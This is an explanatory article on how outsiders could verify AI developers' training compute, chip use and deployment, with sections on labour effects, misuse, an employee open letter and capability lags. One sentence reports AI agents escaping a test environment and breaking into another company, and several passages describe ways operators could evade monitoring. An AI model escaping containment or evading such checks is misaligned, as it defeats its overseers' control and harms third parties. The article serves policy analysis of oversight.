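# Third-party verification of advanced AI: training, computing power and deployment

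## What it means to verify AI from outside

Third-party verification of AI means that someone outside a developer checks the developer's claims about which systems it trained, which chips it trained them on, and which systems it now runs for users. This outsider, called the verifier, may be an auditor, a regulator or another state. The operator is the company or state that runs the chips and makes the claims.

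An operator might tell a government, for example, that a certain data centre trained no model above 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up AI computing). A rule can use such a figure as a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which the rule applies. To confirm the claim, a verifier would need to know how many AI chips the data centre holds, how fast they run, and what they did over the whole period. It would also need to know whether two jobs in the records were halves of a single job, and whether the operator began or finished the training in another building.

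Sometimes the number of chips is enough to verify the claim. A site with 1,000 chips, each capable of at most 10^15 operations a second, would have to run continuously for more than three years to reach 10^26 operations. If the site opened last year, it cannot have reached that total, so the claim is true whatever the operator did there. A site with 100,000 such chips running at 40 per cent of that speed could reach it in 29 days, so a verifier would also need to know what the chips were doing.

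### How a large model is made and served

An AI chip is a processor, such as a data-centre GPU, built for training and running large models. Operators wire thousands of these chips into a cluster, and a data centre houses one or more clusters. A model consists of numbers called weights, of which there can be trillions. In training, the cluster runs text through the model, compares the model's predictions with what came next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, the word fragments that software splits text into.

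By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token. A model with a trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of text therefore costs roughly 10^26 operations. One chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 7,900 years for this, and 30,000 chips would need a little over three months. (These are round figures for illustration, not the specifications of any actual model.)

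Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less computation than training it. The weights no longer change, and each new token takes about two operations per weight, so one such chip could do the arithmetic for a thousand-token answer in about five seconds. Memory mostly determines the minimum number of chips. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which would just fit on ten chips with 100 gigabytes each, with a few more chips needed for working data. Someone who has the weights and wants to run a single copy therefore needs perhaps one rack, while a company with millions of customers runs many copies and may fill a data centre with them.

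This difference limits what verification can guarantee. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, covers only "large-scale" computing, defined as thousands of high-end chips used over several months. The researchers exclude smaller uses partly because checking them would mean intruding on smaller clusters and even consumer hardware. They also concede that a frontier model may be dangerous without large-scale deployment.

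Most proposals nonetheless start from chips, because the other ingredients are harder to control. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, explains that frontier training requires large amounts of compute, and that the machines take up space and can be counted, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. It also notes that production is concentrated, with a single company, TSMC, making about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

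### Monitoring, verification, evaluation, enforcement

Discussions of AI oversight often conflate monitoring with verification. Monitoring means collecting data, for instance from a power meter. A large training run draws high, steady power, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling can look the same on a meter. The reading becomes useful when the verifier checks whether it is consistent with a particular claim.

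That second step is verification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and gives a training compute figure as an example. The paper uses "evaluation" to mean measuring or characterising a model, a system or the organisation behind it. An evaluator can test how well a model finds software flaws without a prior claim to check. The two overlap when a developer claims that its model scored below some level on a test and an outsider runs the test again.

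Enforcement, such as a fine or trade sanctions, follows a finding that a rule was broken. Nuclear arms control separates it from verification. Baker and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. AI hardware could combine the two functions, since a chip that blocks forbidden work would both check compliance and enforce the rules.

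Even a good measurement must be interpreted before it becomes a finding. A United Nations working paper divides verification into monitoring, technical analysis of the results, and a judgement on whether the party is complying, and it describes the process as political as well as technical. Two governments can read the same power log and disagree about whether it shows a violation.

### Who is checking, and how much they distrust

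According to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, the more states trust each other, the less verification they need. The same holds for companies, and trust affects the kind of evidence a verifier needs as well as the amount.

An independent auditor, often hired by the company, works with the company's consent. In a short engagement, the auditor takes many of the company's statements about its training largely at face value, so a hidden run would escape notice. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a four-step scale of confidence. Their sample conclusion for the third step, which is close to the claim about the data centre, is that accounting for the company's compute confirms "no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold". An auditor could write that only after long and deep access. Even then, the conclusion depends on the monitoring equipment working as intended and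 on nobody having tampered with the hardware on its way to the site.

A regulator can legally demand records and punish false ones, which gives a signed declaration some credibility before anyone checks it. How much depends on the chance that a false declaration would be caught. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that rules in the EU, the United States and China include self-reporting by developers, and holds that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification.

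A rival state cannot rely on consent or courts, and it has to allow for the possibility that a government's money, engineers and intelligence service are helping the operator deceive it. It can trust a record signed by a chip only if it also trusts whoever designed and manufactured the chip. It can use satellites and spies, but Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider such unilateral methods of limited use for learning what computations a data centre performs. These methods are better at revealing broadly how a country is investing in chips and power. To learn more about the computations, the rival needs the operator's cooperation, with equipment and procedures that both sides accept.

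Experts disagree about how soon such verification could work. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not verify each other's compliance with rules on data-centre computing if the rules were implemented at the time of writing, but could after about five years of serious effort. Estimates gathered by the UN Scientific Advisory Board for mechanisms built into hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Such a wide range is to be expected, since nobody has yet built this equipment and tested it against a determined state.

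### Four things to establish

Baker and colleagues begin with declarations. Owners and users of large clusters report confidentially which clusters they own and what they ran on them, and whatever they report is a declared workload. The verifier then has four subgoals:

1. Accurate declarations: the operator produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims.
2. Required properties: those models, data and code satisfy the rule.
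3. Known sites accounted for: no large undeclared workload ran in a declared data centre.
4. No hidden sites: there is no undeclared cluster, or scattered collection of chips, large enough for a violation.

Suppose the operator of the 100,000-chip site declares one training run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The verifier checks that this run produced the model on offer (the first subgoal) and was under the limit (the second). The third subgoal concerns the weeks when the records show idle chips or weather forecasting. None of these checks covers a second building across the border. The original claim was about a single data centre, so it would be true even if that building held a model ten times over the threshold.

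The list is complete in the strict sense that if declared uses comply and there are no undeclared uses, then all large-scale uses comply. But small violations under different headings could combine, so Baker and colleagues suggest building a safety margin into the thresholds.

A verification scheme is only about as strong as its weakest part. If a verifier would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, a violator who knows this will build a hidden data centre, and the effective detection rate will be 30 per cent.

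At present the fourth subgoal looks weakest. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company but had located the facilities for only 15 per cent. The share is low partly because Epoch searched only large, visible sites, and inspectors with legal powers would find more. But finding facilities gets harder as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, because small facilities resemble ordinary buildings and there are many more of those to search. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this part of an agreement to fail first, well before the supervision of sites that inspectors already know.

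Baker and colleagues propose six layers for achieving the four subgoals. Each layer is a set of similar methods that would ideally achieve all four without relying on the other layers.

| Layer | What the verifier relies on | Subgoals served |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records signed by the chip; chips that refuse forbidden work | 1, 2 and 3 through the records; 4 through the refusal |
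| Network taps | Data passing between chips | 1 and 3 directly; 2 and 4 with added methods |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical traces | 3 directly; 1, 2 and 4 with added methods |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | All four |
| Interviews of personnel | Inconsistencies and slips in staff accounts | All four |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | All four |

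The added methods include re-running samples of declared work, testing models on separate trusted chips, and tracking chips from the factory onwards. Baker and colleagues class satellite pictures as a supplement rather than one of the six, since an operator can hide a data centre underground or inside another kind of building.

The six layers provide fewer than six independent safeguards. A tap on a known cluster cannot reveal an unknown one, so both off-chip layers depend on tracking chips or locking servers to meet the fourth subgoal. Chips that block forbidden work help only after someone has found the factories and the older chips that lack the feature. The three layers based on people could start soonest, but their reliability is unclear because it depends on how many people a violation would require and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could circumvent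 the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

### Proof against secrecy

No operator would agree to the simplest way of checking the data-centre claim, which is to give the verifier all the weights, training data, code and records of what users asked. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so full disclosure to a competitor or a rival state would give away what took the operator months of computing to make. States also worry that the openness that would demonstrate compliance may make them less secure, which Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. Even the location and size of a computing site can reveal something about a state's strategy.

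The verifier has secrets to keep as well. An operator who sees the test questions in advance can prepare a model to pass them.

Several designs aim to let the verifier check a claim without seeing the confidential material behind it. One uses a trusted execution environment, an area of a chip that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Both sides inspect a test program beforehand. The operator then supplies the model, the verifier supplies the questions, and the program releases only a result such as "pass" or "fail". The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that present chips would protect confidentiality against every state. Another design runs the test in a data centre that both parties guard, where much information may enter but very little may leave.

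*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for a data centre operator and a verifier who distrust each other. The device sits on the lines between the data centre and the outside world and computes hashes of the traffic, which are short fingerprints that change if the data change but do not disclose them. The verifier receives only the hashes. It later picks some of them, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, where they are checked without the verifier seeing them. The operator monitors the line that carries the hashes out to make sure it carries nothing else, and the device removes places in the ordinary traffic where the operator could hide a message.

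The verifier can challenge a random sample of records instead of all of them. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier challenges k at random, it catches at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,200 challenges and one false record in a thousand, the probability is 96 per cent. With one false record in a million, the same number of challenges catches one only about once in 300 attempts. Sampling spares the operator from exposing most of its records and still finds large deceptions, but enforcing a rule that forbids even a tiny amount of some activity would require far more checking.

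### A rule can hold while the risk grows

Even if all of this works and the verifier confirms, beyond reasonable doubt, that the data centre trained no model with more than 10^26 FLOP, this doesn't establish that staying under that limit keeps people safe. Baker and colleagues leave that question to a separate analysis. The same problem applies to a rule that a model must score below some level on a test of dangerous skills, because the test may miss the skill that matters.

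Compute thresholds go out of date as algorithms improve. If a developer can achieve with 10^25 operations what used to take 10^26, developers can pass every inspection while the ability that worried the rule's drafters spreads. Lowering the threshold brings more sites under the rule, including smaller ones, which are the hardest for verifiers to detect. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed compute limit is likely to hold back a given ability forever. They give verification the more limited job of monitoring the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

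## Why outside verification is sought: jobs, misuse and mutual restraint

A government or company might accept limits on its AI work if its rivals did too. If it held back alone, it could lose customers or military advantage to those that kept going. Baker and colleagues add that it might face the same dangers anyway, because a badly secured model from any country could help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes competing AI companies as being in a similar position. Each party to an agreement therefore needs a way to detect cheating by the others in time to respond.

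### When cheating does not pay

How reliable the detection has to be depends on the stakes. Let G be what a party gains by cheating undetected, L what it loses if the verifier catches it, and p the probability that the verifier catches it in time. On average, cheating costs more than it brings in when

p·L > (1 − p)·G

which is the same as p > G/(G + L). Take G = 10, in whatever unit the parties care about. If getting caught costs 20, the verifier deters cheating once p is above 1/3. If it costs only 5, p has to be above 2/3. A verifier with weak sanctions behind it needs twice the detection rate to get the same result.

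This is a simplified inspection game, a type of model that mathematicians have long applied to tax, crime and nuclear safeguards. In *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), an inspector who visits a site catches a violator only some of the time, so p is the chance of a visit multiplied by the chance that a visit finds the violation. An inspector who visits half of all sites and finds 60 per cent of the violations there has a p of 30 per cent, just short of the third needed in the example.

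False alarms raise the required value of p further. If the verifier wrongly accuses honest parties 10 per cent of the time and they suffer the same loss of 20, honesty becomes less attractive, and p must exceed 40 per cent instead of 33.

If everybody complied, inspections would find nothing, and the inspector would also be tempted to save money by stopping them. Cheating would then become worthwhile again. In the standard game, the inspector therefore inspects only some of the time, and the other party sometimes cheats. An agreement can avoid this by fixing the rate of inspection in advance, so that nobody can quietly cut it after a few uneventful years.

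Detection is much more useful if it comes before the violator gets the main benefit. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) gives the example of a state that diverts nuclear material bit by bit and collects its largest reward when it has enough for a bomb. A hidden training run is similar, since most of the benefit comes at the end, when the operator has a finished model that it can copy. If the verifier discovers the run a month after it ends, punishment may be justified, but the operator still has the model.

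A pause in AI development would also become harder to police the longer it lasted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months ahead of the other. Neither improves its models during the pause, but both keep adding chips. At the start, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader's paused models. Two years in, with far more computing power, it would need only 5.7 months. The leader would have less time to react, so the agreement would need more monitoring. In Gan's main example, from month 19 the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going until about month 32, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start.

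Gan assumed the payoffs and growth rates, so the figures in months are not forecasts. But the mechanism is plausible, and it gives governments a reason to develop cheap monitoring before they need it. It also makes deterrence harder when rivals are more evenly matched. If the country behind had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up 4.4 months after the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

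Between states, L depends mostly on how the other side responds when it discovers the violation. Gan assumes that the other side will find restarting development worth the extra cost and risk. If it would rather not respond, because restarting is dangerous or its evidence is ambiguous, L shrinks and even very good detection may not deter anyone.

### Jobs

Fear of job losses is one reason legislators want to know more about what AI companies deploy. The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which studies records from the US payroll processor ADP. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The study divides occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could take over their tasks.

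Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, compared with 15 per cent lower in data up to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of job displacement across the economy.

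Whether AI caused the gap is disputed. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed higher interest rates when an earlier version of the study appeared. Remote work is another possible cause, since people can do many of the jobs that a language model could do from home. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on remote work by occupation from the economists Lambert and Schindler. The table gives their estimates of how much lower employment growth was for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points.

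| What the comparison adjusts for | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work (Lambert and Schindler's measure) | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap. Education explains much more. Adjusting for it shrinks the gap by half or more, and what remains is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. This result is hard to interpret. AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, or something else may have happened to graduate jobs. Some of the divergence between exposed and other occupations also predates ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than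 in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their findings descriptive and say they cannot yet settle what caused the gap.

SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have also found weaker hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI, in both the United States and Britain. Entry-level hiring has therefore probably changed, but it is still unclear how much of the change is due to AI.

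Only AI companies hold the information that would help show whether AI is replacing workers. Payroll records show that a firm employs fewer junior programmers, but not whether it gave their work to an AI system. For evidence of that, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index, in which Anthropic publishes the kinds of task people bring to its model Claude. The index separates uses that automate a task from uses that help a person do it. They found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where automation was common, but found no such pattern where AI mostly assisted people.

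Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard this as their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting jobs, and it rests on figures that one company chose to release. Claude itself did the sorting into automation and assistance. The release behind the main results, from March 2025, covered only the consumer app and left out businesses that connect Claude to their own software, which is where one would expect much of the automation to happen. (Later releases include them, and the link with automation holds there too.)

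An auditor could make such data more useful by checking that the published figures cover all of a company's traffic, independently re-sorting a sample of queries, and getting several companies to count in the same way. The auditor could also report how many AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) work for customers in each industry. If a government capped the number of agents in, say, customer service to give workers time to change jobs, it would need to check that companies kept to the cap. It would also need a definition of "one agent" that stopped companies from evading the cap by merging two agents into one.

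Legislators have so far concentrated on employers. In November 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill that would make big companies and federal agencies tell the Department of Labor about any layoffs they make because of AI (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025). The department would publish quarterly figures that also cover retraining and hiring (Broadband Breakfast, *Senators Introduce Bill Requiring Transparency on AI Job Losses*, 2025). The bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. It had not become law by 3 August 2026, when the law firm Steptoe's tracker of federal AI bills (2026) listed only one enacted measure, on a different subject.

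These reports may not reveal much. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, which reviews this bill and five others, questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. An employer that cuts staff after a bad year and buys AI software in the same month may not know whether AI caused the layoffs. Layoffs may also be the wrong thing to count. In the ADP data, the gap among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring, and firms don't report jobs they decide not to advertise.

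The case for verification on labour grounds is therefore limited. Monitoring chips can show how much inference a data centre performed, but not who lost a job as a result. Several remedies also need no verification of AI. Governments can pay unemployment insurance to anyone out of work, whatever the cause, and can tax AI companies on their ordinary accounts. GovAI recommends strengthening unemployment insurance and designing labour policies that can expand if the effects prove severe. Usage data checked by an auditor with access to a company's records would help governments decide when to expand them. Inspectors in data centres would add little unless a government had set a limit on deployment itself.

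### Misuse

Misuse gives a stronger reason to check on other developers, because it can harm people far from the developer. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. Axios reports that some of these flaws had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The same ability that helps software makers fix flaws can help criminals exploit them. Because much the same software is used everywhere, a government that keeps such a model away from criminals at home gains little if a foreign company releases an equivalent one without safeguards.

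The US government has already restricted models on these grounds. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found its capabilities similar to those that had led to the Anthropic restrictions. Such decisions depend on test results. If the developer supplies them, the government has to trust the developer or find somebody who can repeat the tests.

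Evidence on biological weapons is weaker. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised laboratory trial in which novices worked with or without help from AI models of mid-2025. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the work, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. This counts against the view that those models could turn a beginner into a competent virologist. But with so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it did not test the stronger models released since. To keep this evidence current, a regulator would have to repeat such trials regularly and would need early access to new models.

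Baker and colleagues give several reasons why it is not enough for an outsider to sign up for a developer's product and test it. Such tests would miss systems that the developer never offers to the public, such as one that a state runs for cyber attacks or disinformation. A dishonest developer might recognise the tester's questions or internet address and answer with a safer model. Product tests also reveal little about a model's history, such as whether someone removed its safeguards by further training.

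Verification mechanisms built around large data centres cover only part of the misuse problem, because a single copy of a model runs on far fewer chips than they are designed to monitor. Governments can learn from checks on large training runs that a dangerous model exists, and from testing roughly what it can do. Neither check prevents anyone from using the model once its weights have leaked or the developer has published them. Most verification against misuse therefore has to happen before release, including checks on how well the developer protects the weights.

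### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Industry and government may need more time, they argued, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world control how fast automated AI research advances.

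The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down now, so their request is narrower than some coverage suggested. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of the signatories want the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, but don't want a pause itself. The experts Nolan consulted said that no company can credibly slow down on its own, and that companies want neutral, government-backed rules under which someone verifies that every company has slowed.

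The blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatures on the letter a day after its publication, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. According to a tally thezvi quotes, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed, as did 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. The letter is therefore good evidence of worry among senior researchers, who signed in disproportionate numbers, but weaker evidence about the workforce as a whole. Of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day, 267 did so anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*.

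It helped that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. In September the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called such behaviour a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) and asked companies for a plan, verifiable by third parties, for pacing development.

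The letter does not specify what a verifier would check. The hardware firm amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, suggests some claims to check: that certain chips are only running models, not training them; that a model in internal use is the one that passed agreed tests; or that a training run follows an agreed program and uses agreed data. Amodo builds equipment for such checks and so has a commercial interest in them, but the claims are specific enough to test.

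On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026). Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Smaller internal research continues, so the company's chips are still running, and a competitor would learn very little from its electricity use. To confirm the delay, a verifier would have to distinguish many small experiments from one large run divided into pieces. Amodei argues that voluntary measures aren't enough and that only legislation would secure compliance across the industry.

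Some critics think the letter asks for too little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, argues in comments reproduced by thezvi that security measures and oversight would be useless once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. If he is right, verification would be useful mainly for enforcing a halt before that point, and an agreement that only slowed development would not be enough.

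### The case against slowing down

The US administration does not want a slowdown. In September 2026, two days after Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for one, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Trump sees leadership in AI as central to the contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). He and his allies also dismiss the companies' warnings as overblown or self-serving.

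The suspicion of self-interest has some basis, since the largest companies can afford compliance more easily than smaller competitors. But it is a better argument against trusting companies' claims than against verification, because self-serving claims are the kind that outsiders should check. The administration seems to accept part of this. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six large technology companies that signed the administration's voluntary AI accord agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. A government can thus reject any limit on the speed of development and still want someone to examine how companies control their models.

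Money is another reason. According to Axios, roughly 40 per cent of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A slowdown that lowered those expectations could hurt pension funds and households that have never used a chatbot, and politicians would have to justify that loss well before anyone could show that the slowdown had prevented a disaster.

Similar reasoning appears in China. Baker and colleagues describe the Chinese government as having retreated from stricter AI safety proposals amid arguments that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. They find US legislators also retreating from stricter rules for fear of losing ground to China. Each government can cite the other as its reason for not acting. Verification would address this fear if each government would honour limits once it could check that the other was doing so. If one of them wants to win the race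 whatever the other does, better monitoring will only show that it is refusing limits.

Some opponents of the letter also object to the monitoring itself, and see even preparations for an international agreement as a step towards global tyranny. Baker and colleagues, who favour verification, agree that it could leak secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power if governments built it carelessly, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through hardware. These risks are serious, and they grow with p because the more reliably a system detects cheating, the more its owner can learn about everyone else.

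Slowing AI development in the United States might not hand the lead to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies depend heavily on following American ones, by training on the outputs of US models and copying methods that have already worked. It estimates that they are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow. Slower progress in the United States would leave them with less to copy, so the American lead might shrink by less than the length of the delay. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could perhaps regulate without an agreement with China. It would then still need to verify what its own companies were doing, but it could postpone the much harder task of inspecting a rival's data centres. This argument depends on the estimate of how much Chinese progress comes from imitation, and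 it weakens as Chinese companies do more of their own research.

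## How fast AI capabilities spread between countries

A limit on a dangerous capability works only until someone it doesn't cover has the same capability. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, which is one measure of how long that takes. Other estimates range from three months to more than a year, partly because evaluators compare different groups of models and test different skills.

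### How to measure a lag

Evaluators can measure how fast AI capabilities spread by counting the months between a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) first reaching some level and another model matching it. The second model can be an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, or a model from another country. These two gaps used to be quite separate. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that the open-weight model that matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on WeirdML, a machine-learning test, came more than a year later from Meta, another American company. By 2026 the leading open-weight models were Chinese, so the two gaps now largely overlap, although Chinese companies also keep some models closed.

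Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026). They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly ahead of that model. On average, that date was four months earlier. A previous Epoch AI analysis, with data from January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

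The estimated lag depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. On 28 May the best-scoring open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 151.6 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score a little over six months earlier, on 18 November 2025. But both scores are uncertain, and Edwards and Emberson treat a model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of recalculations with resampled data. If they required a higher score outright, the average lag would be six months instead of four. The four-month figure is the better one for a government that wants to know how soon a rival might have a capability.

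Both figures measure how long ago the frontier was at the level open models have now reached. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index and found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, level with a closed model only 3.4 months older, while the best closed model already had 60. A government restricting a new capability needs to know how long others will take to reach today's frontier, which nobody can measure until they get there. The gap in points gives a hint. In Epoch's data it averaged eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Followers may make the same progress faster, since they know it can be done.

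According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an estimated seven months on average, ranging from four to 14. This gap is longer than the one between open-weight and closed models over roughly the same years, partly because American and European companies made many of the best early open-weight models.

### Tests by the British and American governments

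*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the cyber-attack skills of two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with those of older closed models. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. V4-Pro, released in April, did about as well as Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

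AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. V4-Pro lagged further than that on the network, falling short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not itself at the frontier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

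AISI warns that its figures apply only to cyber skills. Lags differ by skill. For example, open models were about seven months behind in a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

The US Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers more subjects. In spring 2026 it placed V4-Pro about eight months behind, level with GPT-5, and concluded that the gap between the countries was widening, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda and points to an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, in which the gap has held fairly steady. CAISI's next result also does not fit well with a widening gap. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and on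 cyber skills with Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The cyber figure agrees with AISI's.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. On the benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A joint test by the UK and US governments, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found it much further behind in cyber skills. When asked to build working attacks on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In an attack on a simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment is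 preliminary, and its overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based on the browser test alone.

### Why benchmarks can mislead

Developers behind the frontier look closer to it than they are if they tune their models to public tests. Edwards and Emberson cite evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests, plausibly because of such tuning. CAISI's scores, in per cent, show how much the choice of test matters.

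| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| Fixing reported software faults (public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 80.1 |

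All four models score close to full marks in mathematics, so the test no longer separates them. On CAISI's own private test, Mythos Preview scores almost twice as high as GLM-5.2. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding.

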